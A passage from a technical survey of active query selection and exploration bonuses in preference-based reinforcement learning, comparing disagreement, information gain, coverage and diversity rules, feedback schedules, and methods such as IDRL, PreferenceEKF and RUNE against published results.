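The variance of reward differences instead gives too much weight to confidence. It ranks D above B because a probability of 0.99 corresponds to a difference of 4.6 in total reward, and 0.60 to a difference of only 0.4. But all three members already predict that the teacher will prefer $\sigma^1$ in D, and that answer would hardly change the member at 0.99. The earlier pair with predicted differences of 4, 7 and 10 is an extreme case. Its variance of 6 is higher than that of B or D, although every member predicts the answer with near certainty. The variance of probabilities therefore seems the better default for choosing queries.

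### Why the top pairs can repeat one question

Every score so far rates each pair separately, but a session uses many pairs at once. Pairs that show similar behaviour get similar scores, so if one pair ranks near the top of the pool, its near-copies do too.

Suppose a robot has recently started to hop, 5% of the stored segments show hopping, and the reward models disagree about whether hopping is better than everything else but agree about the rest. About 9.5% of random pairs then contain exactly one hopping segment, or 133 pairs in a pool of 1,400. Disagreement selection would rank all 133 at the top and use almost all of the session's 140 queries to find out whether hopping is good. A handful of answers might have been enough to make the reward models agree about hopping, which would have moved the remaining pairs down the ranking, but the program doesn't retrain the models until the session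 is over.

Some repetition is useful when the teacher makes mistakes. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority of three answers to the same question is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But this doesn't justify 133 repetitions, and a program that picks the top-scoring pairs has no control over how many repetitions it gets.

Choosing one query at a time would remove the problem because each choice could use every earlier answer. But with PEBBLE's budget of 1,400 queries, it would mean retraining the reward models 1,400 times instead of ten, with the teacher waiting between queries. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) add in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* that sequential queries prevent several people from answering in parallel, and that participants in an earlier user study of one-at-a-time querying complained about its speed.

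Checking every possible batch to find the best one is not feasible either. Biyik and colleagues calculate that there are about $2.25 \times 10^{16}$ ways to choose 10 queries from 200 candidates. A computer that checked a million batches per second would need around 700 years.

### Coverage selection and hybrids

Coverage selection deals with repetition by ignoring the reward models altogether. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues represent each pair by one long vector $x$, made by joining the states of both segments end to end, and measure the ordinary straight-line distance between vectors. From a pool $G$, they look for a set $C$ of query pairs that makes the largest distance from any pair in the pool to its nearest chosen pair as small as possible:

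$$\min_{C \subset G}\; \max_{g \in G}\; \min_{c \in C}\; \lVert x_g - x_c \rVert$$

Coverage-based selection chooses pairs to minimize the largest distance from any candidate pair to its nearest chosen pair. Solving this exactly would take too long, so these methods use a greedy strategy. They usually start with one pair and repeatedly add the candidate whose nearest chosen pair is farthest away.

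With 1,400 candidates and 140 queries, coverage sampling needs about 196,000 distances, each between two vectors of 100 states. Lee and colleagues report that coverage slowed query selection and did no better than uniform sampling on Quadruped.

Several features of the rule may explain why. It uses queries on pairs whose preference the reward models already predict correctly, such as a standing robot against a fallen one, if those pairs are far from the rest. The greedy step favours outliers, so an unusual fall that occurred once is likely to get a query. The distance between raw states can also be a poor measure of how similar two queries are. Two clips of the same gait, half a stride out of step, differ at every moment and so count as far apart.

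The order of the segments matters too. "Hopping against walking" and "walking against hopping" are the same question, but their vectors are different. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and expect it to matter little, because a random draw will rarely produce the same two segments in both orders. That is true of identical segments, but if many stored clips show hopping and many show walking, the two orders will be equally common, and coverage selection will treat them as separate regions to cover.

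The hybrid rules in B-Pref combine the two approaches. The program draws a pool of pairs, keeps those with the highest disagreement or entropy, and then chooses spread-out centres from those. For example, it might cut 1,400 pairs to 500 by disagreement and then pick 140 of the 500 by coverage. A hybrid takes as much computation as scoring the whole pool plus a smaller coverage search. It should avoid repeating the hopping question and asking about pairs with obvious answers. However, Lee and colleagues found that plain disagreement and plain entropy beat the other rules on Quadruped, so adding coverage didn't help there.

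### Where spreading out the batch does help

Biyik and colleagues study a smaller problem in which spreading out the batch helps. Their reward model is a weighted sum of a few hand-chosen features. For a simulated car, these are its distance from the nearest lane, speed, heading and distance from another vehicle. The person's predicted answer depends only on $w^\top\psi$, where $w$ is the vector of weights and $\psi$ is the difference between the two trajectories' features. Two queries with the same $\psi$ are therefore the same question, and the closer two $\psi$ vectors are, the more their queries overlap.

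They compare several ways of choosing a batch of 10 queries. All start from the 200 queries in the pool with the highest individual information gain. Information gain serves the same purpose here as disagreement does in the robot experiments above.

- Greedy selection takes the top 10 and ignores overlap.
- Medoid selection groups the 200 queries into 10 clusters and takes the most central query from each.
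- Boundary medoid selection does the same but considers only queries on the outer edge of the set, to push the choices farther apart.
- Successive elimination finds the two closest queries, drops the one with less information gain, and repeats this until 10 are left.

An earlier conference paper on these methods, *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), found that the three rules that spread out the batch did significantly better than greedy selection in simulation. It also found that successive elimination beat medoid selection. The 2021 paper on *APReL*, a software library that implements the same rules, describes successive elimination as often the most data-efficient.

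Biyik and colleagues' preferred method uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over sets that gives higher probability to sets of dissimilar items. Each query has a score $q_i$, and each two queries have a similarity $S_{ij}$ that falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between their $\psi$ vectors grows. In its simplest setting, the method builds a matrix with entries $L_{ij} = q_i S_{ij} q_j$ and makes the probability of a batch proportional to the determinant of the rows and columns that belong to it. For a batch of two queries, that is

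$$\det L = q_i^2\, q_j^2 \left(1 - S_{ij}^2\right)$$

If the two queries are identical, $S_{ij} = 1$ and the batch has zero probability, however high the scores are.

Pairs B and D from the table illustrate this, with the variance of probabilities as the score. Suppose the pool also contains a near-copy of B with the same score and a similarity of 0.99 to B, while D has a similarity of 0.1 to B. The determinant is $2.8 \times 10^{-6}$ for B with its copy and $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ for B with D. The dissimilar batch is almost five times as likely, although D's score is less than a third of B's. Finding the most probable batch exactly is again too hard, so Biyik and colleagues build it one query at a time, adding the one that increases the determinant most. They report the best learning performance with this method.

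So a diversity rule depends heavily on its measure of similarity. With a handful of meaningful features and a linear reward, distance in $\psi$ reflects how much two questions overlap. With a neural reward model over raw robot states, distance between states may not reflect overlap, yet B-Pref's coverage rule used that distance. The B-Pref result therefore doesn't show that repeated questions are harmless on Quadruped. They may be harmful, and the hybrids may have failed to detect them. A natural alternative would be to compare the ensemble members' predictions on different pairs. If the same members lean the same way on two pairs, the two questions probably overlap.

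### How large the pool should be

The size of the candidate pool controls how strongly a score affects the choice. If the pool is as large as the session, the program queries everything in it, which is uniform sampling. With ten times as many candidates, it queries the top 10%.

In the hopping example, a small pool provides some diversity as a side effect, because it contains too few near-copies to fill the session. A pool of 280, twice the session's size, would contain about 27 hopping pairs, so at least 113 of the 140 queries would go to other questions. A pool of 1,400 would contain about 133 hopping pairs, nearly enough to fill the session, and a pool of 14,000 would contain about 1,330, more than nine times as many as the session has queries.

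A large pool also brings limited gains when the score predicts a query's usefulness poorly. Gleave and Irving's three-member language-model ensembles had a correlation of 0.25 between disagreement and error. If a robot ensemble's disagreement had the same correlation with a query's usefulness, and both were normally distributed, the top 10% of a pool by disagreement would be about 0.44 standard deviations more useful than an average pair, and the top 1% about 0.67. Selecting the same number of queries from the top 1% instead of the top 10% would require ten times as many candidates and take ten times as much computation to score them. It would add about 0.23 standard deviations of usefulness, before any loss from repetitive queries.

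The score may also become less reliable during training. *PB$^2$* (2025), which trains a population of varied policies to produce more varied queries, reports that reward ensembles lose their diversity quickly. Once the members nearly agree on every pair in the pool, ranking by variance mostly picks out small random differences, and a larger pool only yields more extreme ones. Drawing more candidates from the same buffer also can't add behaviour the policy has never produced.

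### How many queries to ask in each session

A feedback schedule divides the budget over training. Early queries stop the policy from training for long on a bad reward model, while queries held back for later can cover behaviour that only a better policy produces. PEBBLE spreads the budget evenly. In their robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues collected 25% of the comparisons from a randomly initialised policy before training, and after $T$ frames they asked queries at a rate proportional to

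$$\frac{2\times10^6}{T + 2\times10^6}$$

so the rate halves after two million frames and falls to a quarter after six million.

The default schedule in imitation is milder. It uses 10% of the query budget at the start and divides the rest in proportion to $1/(1+t)$, where $t$ runs from 0 at the beginning of training to 1 at the end. With 1,000 queries and five later rounds, it makes 100 queries at the start and then 254, 204, 170, 145 and 127. A constant schedule would make 180 in each of the five rounds.

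In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues compared three schedules with the same total budget: a constant one, a decreasing one roughly proportional to $T/(T+t)$, and an increasing one roughly proportional to $(T+t)/T$, where $t$ is the current time step and $T$ is the episode length. The decreasing schedule doubled the size of the first session, and the increasing schedule halved it. Over ten runs with the Oracle teacher, neither gave a large gain in most environments, and they judged both less effective than the constant schedule. They suggest adapting the schedule during training but leave that to future work.

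The test covers a fairly narrow range, since it only halved or doubled the first session. Extreme schedules can do harm. When Christiano and colleagues asked every query at the start, the policy exploited the gaps in the reward model.

The number of queries per session also affects how much repetition active selection produces. B-Pref's locomotion experiments divide the budget into ten sessions, for example 2,000 queries in sessions of 200. Its robot-arm experiments use 200 sessions, for example 20,000 queries in sessions of 100. A locomotion session uses a tenth of the budget before the reward models can learn from any of its answers, compared with 0.5% for a robot-arm session. If repeated questions are a serious problem, the effect should appear mainly in locomotion.

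A decreasing schedule makes this worse because it puts the largest session first, before the reward models have trained on any answers. Their disagreement then comes entirely from their random starting weights, so there is little reason to expect choosing queries by disagreement to work better than choosing them at random.

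## Estimating what an answer would be worth

Disagreement and entropy measure how unsure the reward models are about an answer. The score that Christiano and colleagues would have preferred, and that Lee and colleagues also name as the ideal, is the expected value of information: how much an answer is likely to improve the policy. Let $G(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns, which is uncertain. The value of a query $q$ is then

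$$\sum_{y} P(y \mid q)\, \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[G(\pi) \mid y\right] \;-\; \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[G(\pi)\right]$$

where $y$ runs over the possible answers. The second term is what the best policy earns on average if the robot has to choose now. The first is what it earns if the robot can choose after hearing the answer.

Suppose a robot can walk, which earns a reward of 10 for certain, or hop, which earns 4 or 12 with equal probability. Without more information it should walk, because hopping earns 8 on average. If an answer revealed what hopping earns, the robot would hop in half the cases and earn 12, and walk in the other half and earn 10. That averages 11, so the answer is worth 1. Now suppose hopping earns either 1 or 9. The reward models disagree about hopping as much as before, but the robot should walk whatever the answer is, so the answer is worth nothing.

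For a deep policy, the first term takes far too much computation. Each candidate pair has two possible answers, ignoring ties, and each answer requires refitting the reward model and training a new policy on it. A pool of 1,400 pairs therefore requires training 2,800 policies. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, report that an ordinary training run on simulated locomotion tasks took about 20 hours on one graphics card. At that speed, scoring one pool on one card would take more than six years. Continuing from the current policy would take less computation than starting afresh, but one answer changes the reward model only slightly, and random seeds can easily make two training runs on the same reward differ by more than the effect of that change.

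Expected policy divergence, a 2015 method by Daniel and colleagues, partly estimates an answer's worth. It updates the policy for each possible answer and picks the query that changes the policy most. Lindner and colleagues ran it on small grid worlds, but it took too much computation for their larger robot experiments. On the grids, it led to worse policies than their own method, since a large change in the policy may not be an improvement.

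### Information gain

A cheaper target leaves the policy out and measures only how much an answer would reveal about the reward. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, start from a probability distribution over the model's parameters $\theta$ and define a query's information gain as the expected drop in that distribution's entropy:

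$$H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[H(\theta \mid y)\right]$$

Computed this way, it still needs a new distribution over $\theta$ for every candidate and every answer. But information gain is symmetric: the answer tells as much about the parameters as the parameters tell about the answer. Both quantities equal $H(\theta) + H(y) - H(\theta, y)$, so the same number is also

$$H(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[H(y \mid \theta)\right]$$

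An ensemble of $N$ reward models can stand in for the distribution over $\theta$. The expression then becomes the entropy of the mean prediction minus the mean entropy of the members' predictions:

$$H(\bar P) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(P_i)$$

It requires no retraining, because the program has already computed every $P_i$.

For Pair B in the table above, with preference probabilities of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.10, the two calculations give the same gain. Before the query, the three members are equally credible, so the entropy over them is $\log 3$, or 1.099. If the teacher prefers $\sigma^1$, Bayes' rule multiplies each member's weight by the probability it gave to that answer. After normalization, the weights are 0.56, 0.38 and 0.06, with an entropy of 0.865. If the teacher prefers $\sigma^0$, they are 0.07, 0.29 and 0.64, with an entropy of 0.830. The expected entropy after the query is 0.849,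 so the gain is 0.250 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). The shortcut gives $0.691 - 0.441 = 0.250$. The most that any two-way answer can be worth is 0.693 nats.

Pair D scores 0.116, C scores 0.004 and A scores 0. The variance of probabilities puts the four pairs in the same order. This is not a coincidence, because when the members' predictions are close together,

$$\text{information gain} \approx \frac{\text{variance of the probabilities}}{2\,\bar P\,(1-\bar P)}$$

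Information gain is about equal to the variance multiplied by a factor that depends only on the mean prediction. The factor is 2 when the mean is 0.5 and 5.6 when the mean is 0.9, so information gain favours pairs whose answer the ensemble can mostly predict more than variance does. For example, suppose three ensemble members give probabilities of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70 for one pair, and 0.75, 0.99 and 0.99 for another. The first pair has twice the variance (0.027 against 0.013), but the second has the higher information gain (0.078 against 0.055), because an unexpected answer to it would almost rule out the two confident members.

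That reasoning fails if the unexpected answer is a mistake. Christiano and colleagues assume that the teacher answers at random 10% of the time, which pulls the members' probabilities towards 0.5. With that correction, the first pair's information gain is 0.044 and the second's is 0.043, so the first pair ranks higher again. Choosing queries by information gain without allowing for mistakes probably uses too many of them on pairs with nearly obvious answers.

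The difference between information gain and vote counting is larger. Houlsby and colleagues tested both on ordinary classification and preference datasets, using Gaussian processes, which keep an explicit probability distribution over functions. Vote counting and plain entropy both did poorly on an artificial dataset with a block of randomly labelled points on the boundary between the classes, because neither distinguishes a noisy label from an unknown one. On many of the real datasets entropy did as well as information gain, which suggests that those datasets contained little noise. If so, the choice of score should matter more with human teachers than with the Oracle teacher.

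### Shin, Dragan and Brown's comparison

Shin and colleagues give the fullest comparison of disagreement and information gain on control tasks. They selected queries from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour, fitted a reward model to the answers, and labelled the whole dataset with the predicted rewards. They then trained a policy on the labelled data by offline reinforcement learning, in which the policy never acts in the environment during training. This setting isolates query selection quite well because the policy can't change which clips are available.

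Testing on recorded behaviour can be misleading, however, because a policy that copies good behaviour does well whatever the reward. Shin and colleagues replaced the true rewards in 17 datasets with zeros or a constant, and on many of them the policy did about as well as before. They therefore based their conclusions on five datasets where the substitution reduced performance by at least 20%.

They represented uncertainty with either an ensemble of seven reward models or dropout, which switches off a random part of a network each time it makes a prediction, so that one network gives many different predictions. They applied dropout to the last layer and ran each segment through the network 30 times. With each method, they tried choosing queries by disagreement (vote variance) and by information gain, and compared all four combinations with random queries. A simulated teacher gave error-free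 answers. The budgets were tiny, with five random queries and then five chosen ones in the small maze, and 50 random queries and then 150 chosen ones in the HalfCheetah running task.

The scores below are averages over three random seeds. A score of 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward, and 0 matches a random policy.

| Dataset | Random queries | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
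|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| HalfCheetah, random behaviour | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Kitchen robot arm | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |

Shin and colleagues conclude that ensemble disagreement is the best choice and state that it beat random queries on all five tasks. In their reported results it did so on four, and random queries won by 21 points on the fifth, merging traffic. Across all 16 datasets they report, disagreement beat random queries on 14, though by less than five points on six of those. Information gain with the same ensemble beat random queries on 10. Dropout mostly did worse than random queries.

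With only three seeds, the measured advantage of choosing queries by disagreement rather than at random depends heavily on one or two runs. Switching to the interquartile mean, which here gives the middle run two-thirds of the weight, cuts that advantage from 14.8 points to 0.8 on the medium maze and from 17.6 to 2.3 on HalfCheetah, but raises it from 25 to 63 on the kitchen task.

The ranking also depends on the algorithm that trains the policy. The table uses advantage-weighted regression, which imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those that led to high reward. When Shin and colleagues switched to conservative Q-learning, another offline algorithm, information gain scored 100.4 on the small maze and 115.4 on the medium maze, random queries scored 87.0 and 41.1, and disagreement scored 54.8 and 33.1.

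After ten rounds of queries, Shin and colleagues measured how often each reward model predicted the teacher's preference on new pairs of segments. Choosing queries by ensemble disagreement gave more accurate reward models than random queries on all six tasks they checked, for example 78% against 69% on the medium maze. On merging traffic, its reward model was right 88% of the time against 84%, but it produced the worse policy. Dropout disagreement reached 80% on the medium maze, but its policy scored 19 points lower than the one from random queries. The chosen queries taught the reward models more about the teacher's preferences, but this didn't reliably improve the policy.

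Active selection did not help in a small study with people. Six participants each answered 100 random queries about the medium maze, and Shin and colleagues then trained reward models on 15 of each participant's answers, chosen at random or actively. The policies earned an average of 119.8 with random choice, 117.3 with ensemble disagreement and 116.8 with ensemble information gain. They attribute this to the small pools, and argue that active selection matters more when there are more queries to choose from. But when they pooled all six participants' answers, giving 600 from which to choose 15, disagreement still tied with random choice (122.6 against 122.5).

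The benefit of choosing queries by disagreement also depends on the size of the budget. On HalfCheetah, disagreement's lead over random queries was largest when training began with 50 random answers, and smaller with 25 or 100. Shin and colleagues suggest that 25 answers are too few to train an ensemble whose disagreement is informative, while 100 are enough to learn a good reward without active selection. If so, active selection helps only when the number of answers falls between these extremes.

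Information gain was less sensitive than disagreement to ensemble size. On one hopping dataset, reducing the ensemble from seven members to three lowered the return from 1,116 to 1,025 with disagreement, but only from 1,092 to 1,089 with information gain. Information gain still uses each member's confidence when there are few votes. Since robotics systems usually train three reward models, this is a practical reason to use information gain, though the result comes from a single dataset and three seeds.

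### Tracking a distribution over weights

An ensemble of three or seven models only crudely approximates a probability distribution over reward functions. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* introduces PreferenceEKF, which instead keeps an explicit distribution and draws as many reward models from it as needed.

The obstacle is size. A reward network with two layers of 64 units has about 5,400 weights when it takes HalfCheetah's 17 inputs. A Gaussian distribution over all of them needs a covariance matrix with 29 million entries, and the matrix grows with the square of the number of weights. PreferenceEKF restricts the weights to a 200-dimensional subspace, which needs only 40,000 entries:

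$$\theta = A z + \theta_*$$

Here $\theta_*$ is one trained set of weights, $z$ is a list of 200 numbers, and the fixed matrix $A$ converts $z$ into changes to all the weights. To find $A$, the program trains a network on eight answered queries, saves 200 snapshots of the weights during training, and extracts the main directions in which the weights moved. After that, training only has to maintain a Gaussian distribution over $z$.

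After each answer, an extended Kalman filter updates this Gaussian. The filter approximates the Bradley-Terry formula with a straight line near the current estimate. It shifts the mean in proportion to the gap between the predicted probability and the teacher's answer, and narrows the distribution in the directions the answer gives information about. Each update uses only the newest answer, whereas an ensemble normally retrains on all of them. To score candidate queries, the program draws 100 values of $z$, turns each into a full reward network, and computes information gain from the networks' predictions.

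The experiments covered 12 datasets of running robots, a robot hand twirling a pen, and mazes. Each run chose 60 queries from a pool of 150,000, and a simulated teacher answered roughly 5–15% of them wrongly. The reward models were scored on the probability they gave to the right answers on 3,000 held-out queries, over 12 seeds. PreferenceEKF predicted these answers better than an ensemble of five reward models and trained about five times as fast. It stayed ahead when both methods used five reward models, so the number of reward models alone doesn't explain its lead.

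Active query selection contributed little to that lead. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* summarises each learning curve by its normalised area, which reflects both how fast and how far the reward model improved. Active selection added 0.12 to the ensemble's area but only 0.01 to PreferenceEKF's, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant ($p = 0.077$). When both used active selection, PreferenceEKF was 0.05 ahead, so with random queries it was still about 0.04 ahead of an ensemble that chose its own. At this budget, how well a method learns from each answer seems to matter more than which queries it selects.

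Information gain did better here than it had for Shin and colleagues. It was the only score with which active selection did at least as well as random queries for all five ways of representing uncertainty. With disagreement or entropy, the two strongest methods did no better with active queries than with random ones. However, both studies measured disagreement as the variance of votes. Neither compared information gain with the variance of probabilities, which B-Pref uses, and the approximation above suggests that those two scores would usually pick similar pairs.

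As in Shin and colleagues' work, better reward models didn't lead to better policies. Offline reinforcement learning on the learned rewards produced similar returns for every method, equal to or slightly below those from the true reward. On crowd-sourced human answers, no method predicted preferences well and none gained from active selection. The paper suggests that annotators wanted different things, which a single Gaussian can't represent.

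### Looking only for what separates the best policies

Lindner and colleagues focus on the policy without computing the full value of information. In one of their examples, a robot collects food for a person whose tastes are unknown. It can make four moves, and only two routes are worth considering. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to learn only whether the person prefers the apple on one route or the corn on the other. That takes two queries, while a method for learning the whole reward function would need queries about all four foods.

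Their method, IDRL, builds a set of candidate policies by drawing several reward functions from the current distribution and training a policy on each. It then finds the two policies, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, whose difference in total reward is most uncertain, and selects the query with the highest information gain about that difference:

$$q^* = \arg\max_q \; I\big(G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2);\, y\big)$$

If both policies show a behaviour equally often, its reward cancels out of the difference between their returns, however uncertain that reward is. A constant offset between reward models also cancels out if the episodes are equally long.

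The clearest gains came in a corridor where a simulated robot has to move forward and stop at a goal. The teacher rated single clips instead of comparing two. Lindner and colleagues measured regret after 20 queries, which is how much less true reward the policy earned than one trained on the true reward. For a swimming robot, regret was 2.4 with IDRL, 11.8 with uniform sampling and 13.3 with ordinary information gain about the reward. For a four-legged robot, the figures were 2.2, 15 and 17.2. Ordinary information gain spread its queries over the whole corridor, including parts the policy would never need. IDRL's reward model was accurate where the choice of policy depended on it, though not necessarily more accurate overall.

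IDRL took about 40 hours in the corridor, compared with two or three for the other methods, mostly because it kept retraining the candidate policies. Training them only once, at the start, cut the time to 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the four-legged robot. Regret rose to 7.6 and 12, respectively, but was still lower than with the other methods.

Lindner and colleagues also built a version for neural reward models and tested it on eight standard simulated control tasks, with 1,400 comparisons and five seeds per task. It keeps three candidate policies and continues to train them as answers arrive. Averaged over the tasks, it learned good policies faster than uniform sampling or ordinary information gain, but the results varied by task. It was clearly better on Hopper, about equal on Walker2d and worse than uniform sampling on HalfCheetah. It also took about 80 hours per run instead of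 20.

Some of the average gain came from the clips available to IDRL, not from how it chose among them. The three extra policies also act in the environment, which adds clips of their behaviour to the candidate pool, and the other methods had no such source. When Lindner and colleagues removed those clips, performance usually fell, although it improved on Swimmer. Giving uniform sampling the same enlarged pool would be a fairer test of the selection rule.

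## Exploration bonuses where the learned reward is uncertain

Every selection rule described so far chooses among clips already in the replay buffer. If the robot has never pulled the drawer open, no rule can select a clip of an open drawer to show the teacher. *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* argues that this limited coverage largely determines how far a reward model can be trusted, because the model's predictions are reliable for behaviour similar to its training clips and poor for other behaviour. An exploration bonus widens that coverage by giving the policy extra reward for steps on which the reward models disagree, so that clips of those steps can enter the next round of queries.

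### How RUNE computes its bonus

RUNE, the method of Liang and colleagues, adds one term to PEBBLE's reward. At training step $t$, the policy receives

$$\hat r_{\text{total}}(s,a) = \bar r(s,a) + \beta_t\,\hat r_{\text{std}}(s,a), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0\,(1-\rho)^t$$

where $\bar r$ is the average prediction of the three reward models, $\hat r_{\text{std}}$ is their standard deviation, and $\beta_t$ is a weight that starts at $\beta_0 = 0.05$ and shrinks at the decay rate $\rho$.

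Suppose the three models give a step the rewards 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is about 0.245, so at the start of training the bonus is $0.05 \times 0.245$, or about 0.012, and the total is 0.212. This step scores higher than one that all three models rate at 0.21, but lower than one they all rate at 0.22. RUNE keeps every predicted reward between −1 and 1, so the standard deviation of three predictions is at most 0.94 and the bonus at most 0.047. The bonus therefore mainly affects choices between behaviours that the reward models already rate about equally.

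The bonus fits into the training loop as follows.

1. After each feedback session, the program retrains the three reward models on all the answers so far.
2. It then goes through the whole replay buffer and gives every entry two new numbers, the mean prediction and the standard deviation.
3. Until the next session, the policy trains on random batches from the buffer. The program multiplies the standard deviation by the current $\beta_t$ just before each update, so the weight can keep falling without another pass through the buffer.
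4. The policy acts in the environment, and its new behaviour supplies candidates for the next session's queries.

The stored numbers stay exact between sessions because the reward models change only when new answers arrive.

Liang and colleagues tried three decay rates, and the weight behaves very differently under each of them:

| Decay rate $\rho$ | Steps until the weight halves | Weight after 10,000 steps | Weight after 100,000 steps |
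|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 693 | 0.000002 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 6,931 | 0.018 | 0.000002 |
| 0.00001 | 69,314 | 0.045 | 0.018 |

RUNE's settings list an interaction time of 10,000 steps. If that is the gap between feedback sessions, the fastest decay removes the bonus before the second session, and only the slowest keeps it for more than a few sessions. The decay schedule depends only on the number of steps, so the bonus fades at the same speed whether the teacher has given 50 answers or 5,000.

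*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a bonus changes the reward the policy maximises, so a bonus that persists can make the final policy suboptimal. This is a good reason to make the bonus's weight fade, since the standard deviation across reward models may not reach zero by itself. Comparisons cannot remove constant offsets between the models.

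Another limitation is that RUNE computes the bonus only for steps in the buffer, although the reward models could also estimate their disagreement about steps the robot has never taken. Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a general weakness of bonuses added to the reward, because they encourage an agent to return to an uncertain place but not to go there for the first time. The paper's method instead adds a bonus to the estimated long-term value of each action when the agent chooses what to do. The bonus is the largest prediction error among a set of networks that learn to predict fixed random functions, and it tends to be high for untried actions. The method did better than two reward-bonus methods on classic exploration problems, but those tasks had a known reward and no teacher.

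### What the Meta-World experiments found

Liang and colleagues tested RUNE on Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, using a simulated teacher that never makes mistakes. They added it to PEBBLE on six tasks and to PrefPPO, an updated version of the 2017 method, on a button-pressing task. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the final success rate over five runs.

| Task | Queries | Without RUNE | With RUNE | Queries | Without RUNE | With RUNE |
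|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 10,000 | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 1 ± 0 | 5,000 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.8 ± 0.4 | 1 ± 0 | 5,000 | 0.8 ± 0.08 | 0.9 ± 0.14 |
| Door Unlock | 5,000 | 0.66 ± 0.42 | 0.8 ± 0.4 | 2,500 | 0.64 ± 0.45 | 0.8 ± 0.4 |
| Door Open | 4,000 | 1 ± 0 | 1 ± 0 | 2,000 | 0.9 ± 0.2 | 1 ± 0 |
| Door Close | 1,000 | 1 ± 0 | 1 ± 0 | 500 | 0.8 ± 0.4 | 1 ± 0 |
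| Window Close | 1,000 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 1 ± 0 | 500 | 0.86 ± 0.28 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Button Press (PrefPPO) | 20,000 | 0.46 ± 0.20 | 0.64 ± 0.18 | 10,000 | 0.35 ± 0.31 | 0.51 ± 0.27 |

RUNE's mean success rate was higher in 12 of the 14 comparisons and tied at 100% in the other two. Averaged over the six PEBBLE tasks, RUNE succeeded 95% of the time with the smaller budget, compared with 90% for PEBBLE with twice as many queries.

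However, the one-standard-deviation ranges overlap in every row, and some of the gaps are due to a single run. A mean of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4 is only possible if about four runs succeed every time and one fails every time. So on Sweep Into with 10,000 queries, PEBBLE had one failed run and RUNE had none. If one run in ten fails by chance, it is equally likely to be from either method. Runs on Sweep Into can vary even more when the teacher makes mistakes. Li and colleagues trained PEBBLE on this task with a teacher who answers wrongly at random 10% of the time, and got a return of 850 with a standard deviation of 934.

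The tuning also favours RUNE. Liang and colleagues tried three decay rates for RUNE and reported the best result, but ran PEBBLE with its original settings. A method with a true success rate of 80% would succeed in all five runs about 33% of the time, but at least one of three equally good settings would do so about 70% of the time. If the success rates in the table were also tuned this way, part of the improvement could come from picking the luckiest setting. RUNE never did worse, which is still some evidence of a real benefit, but the benefit is probably smaller than the difference in means.

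RUNE also did better in two further tests. On Window Close, Liang and colleagues cut the number of queries per session from 50 to 10. PEBBLE's final success rate fell a lot, while RUNE's stayed high. They also measured the EPIC distance between each learned reward and the true one, which ignores differences that don't change which policy is best, such as a constant shift. RUNE's reward models got closer to the true reward, and did so sooner. Liang and colleagues made this comparison on steps from a policy that moves at random, to cover a wide range of states. But a robot arm moving at random rarely opens a door, so the measurement probably includes few of the steps that matter most for the task.

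These experiments don't show how the bonus works with uniform sampling, because RUNE's listed settings select queries by disagreement and Liang and colleagues report no run with random queries. The effects of the bonus and of disagreement selection could easily depend on each other. If the bonus leads the robot to a rare new behaviour, few random pairs will include it, while disagreement selection may rank most of those pairs at the top of its pool, as with the hopping robot. The bonus could then be much less effective with uniform sampling. Alternatively, it could replace active selection, because random queries from a buffer full of uncertain behaviour are informative anyway. Comparing all four combinations, with and without the bonus under each selection rule, would settle this.

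### Bonuses that don't use the reward model

Liang and colleagues also compared RUNE with three bonuses that reward novelty in general:

- State entropy pays for the distance between the current state and its $k$-th nearest neighbour, as in PEBBLE's pre-training. For speed, it looks for neighbours in a random batch of 512 states from the buffer.
- Dynamics disagreement, which Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta introduced in 2019, trains five networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, and pays for the variance of their predictions.
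- Prediction error trains one such network and pays for how wrong it is.

All three learned faster than plain PEBBLE, and RUNE learned faster than all three on every task. Liang and colleagues conclude that reward uncertainty suits this setting because it steers the robot towards behaviour that matters to the teacher. For example, a robot arm may reach new states by waving its gripper, but if the reward models all predict the same low reward for waving, RUNE adds no exploration bonus.

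But general novelty bonuses also helped, so some of RUNE's gain over PEBBLE probably comes simply from exploring more. That would explain why ensembles of three, five and seven reward models performed about the same. The comparison between bonuses is also slightly uneven, because every method used a starting weight of 0.05 even though the bonuses have different units. RUNE's bonus can't exceed 0.94 before weighting. A distance between raw states has no such limit, and the variance of next-state predictions may be tiny because a robot arm moves little in one step. Unless the code rescales the bonuses, the same weight could be too large for one and too small for another.

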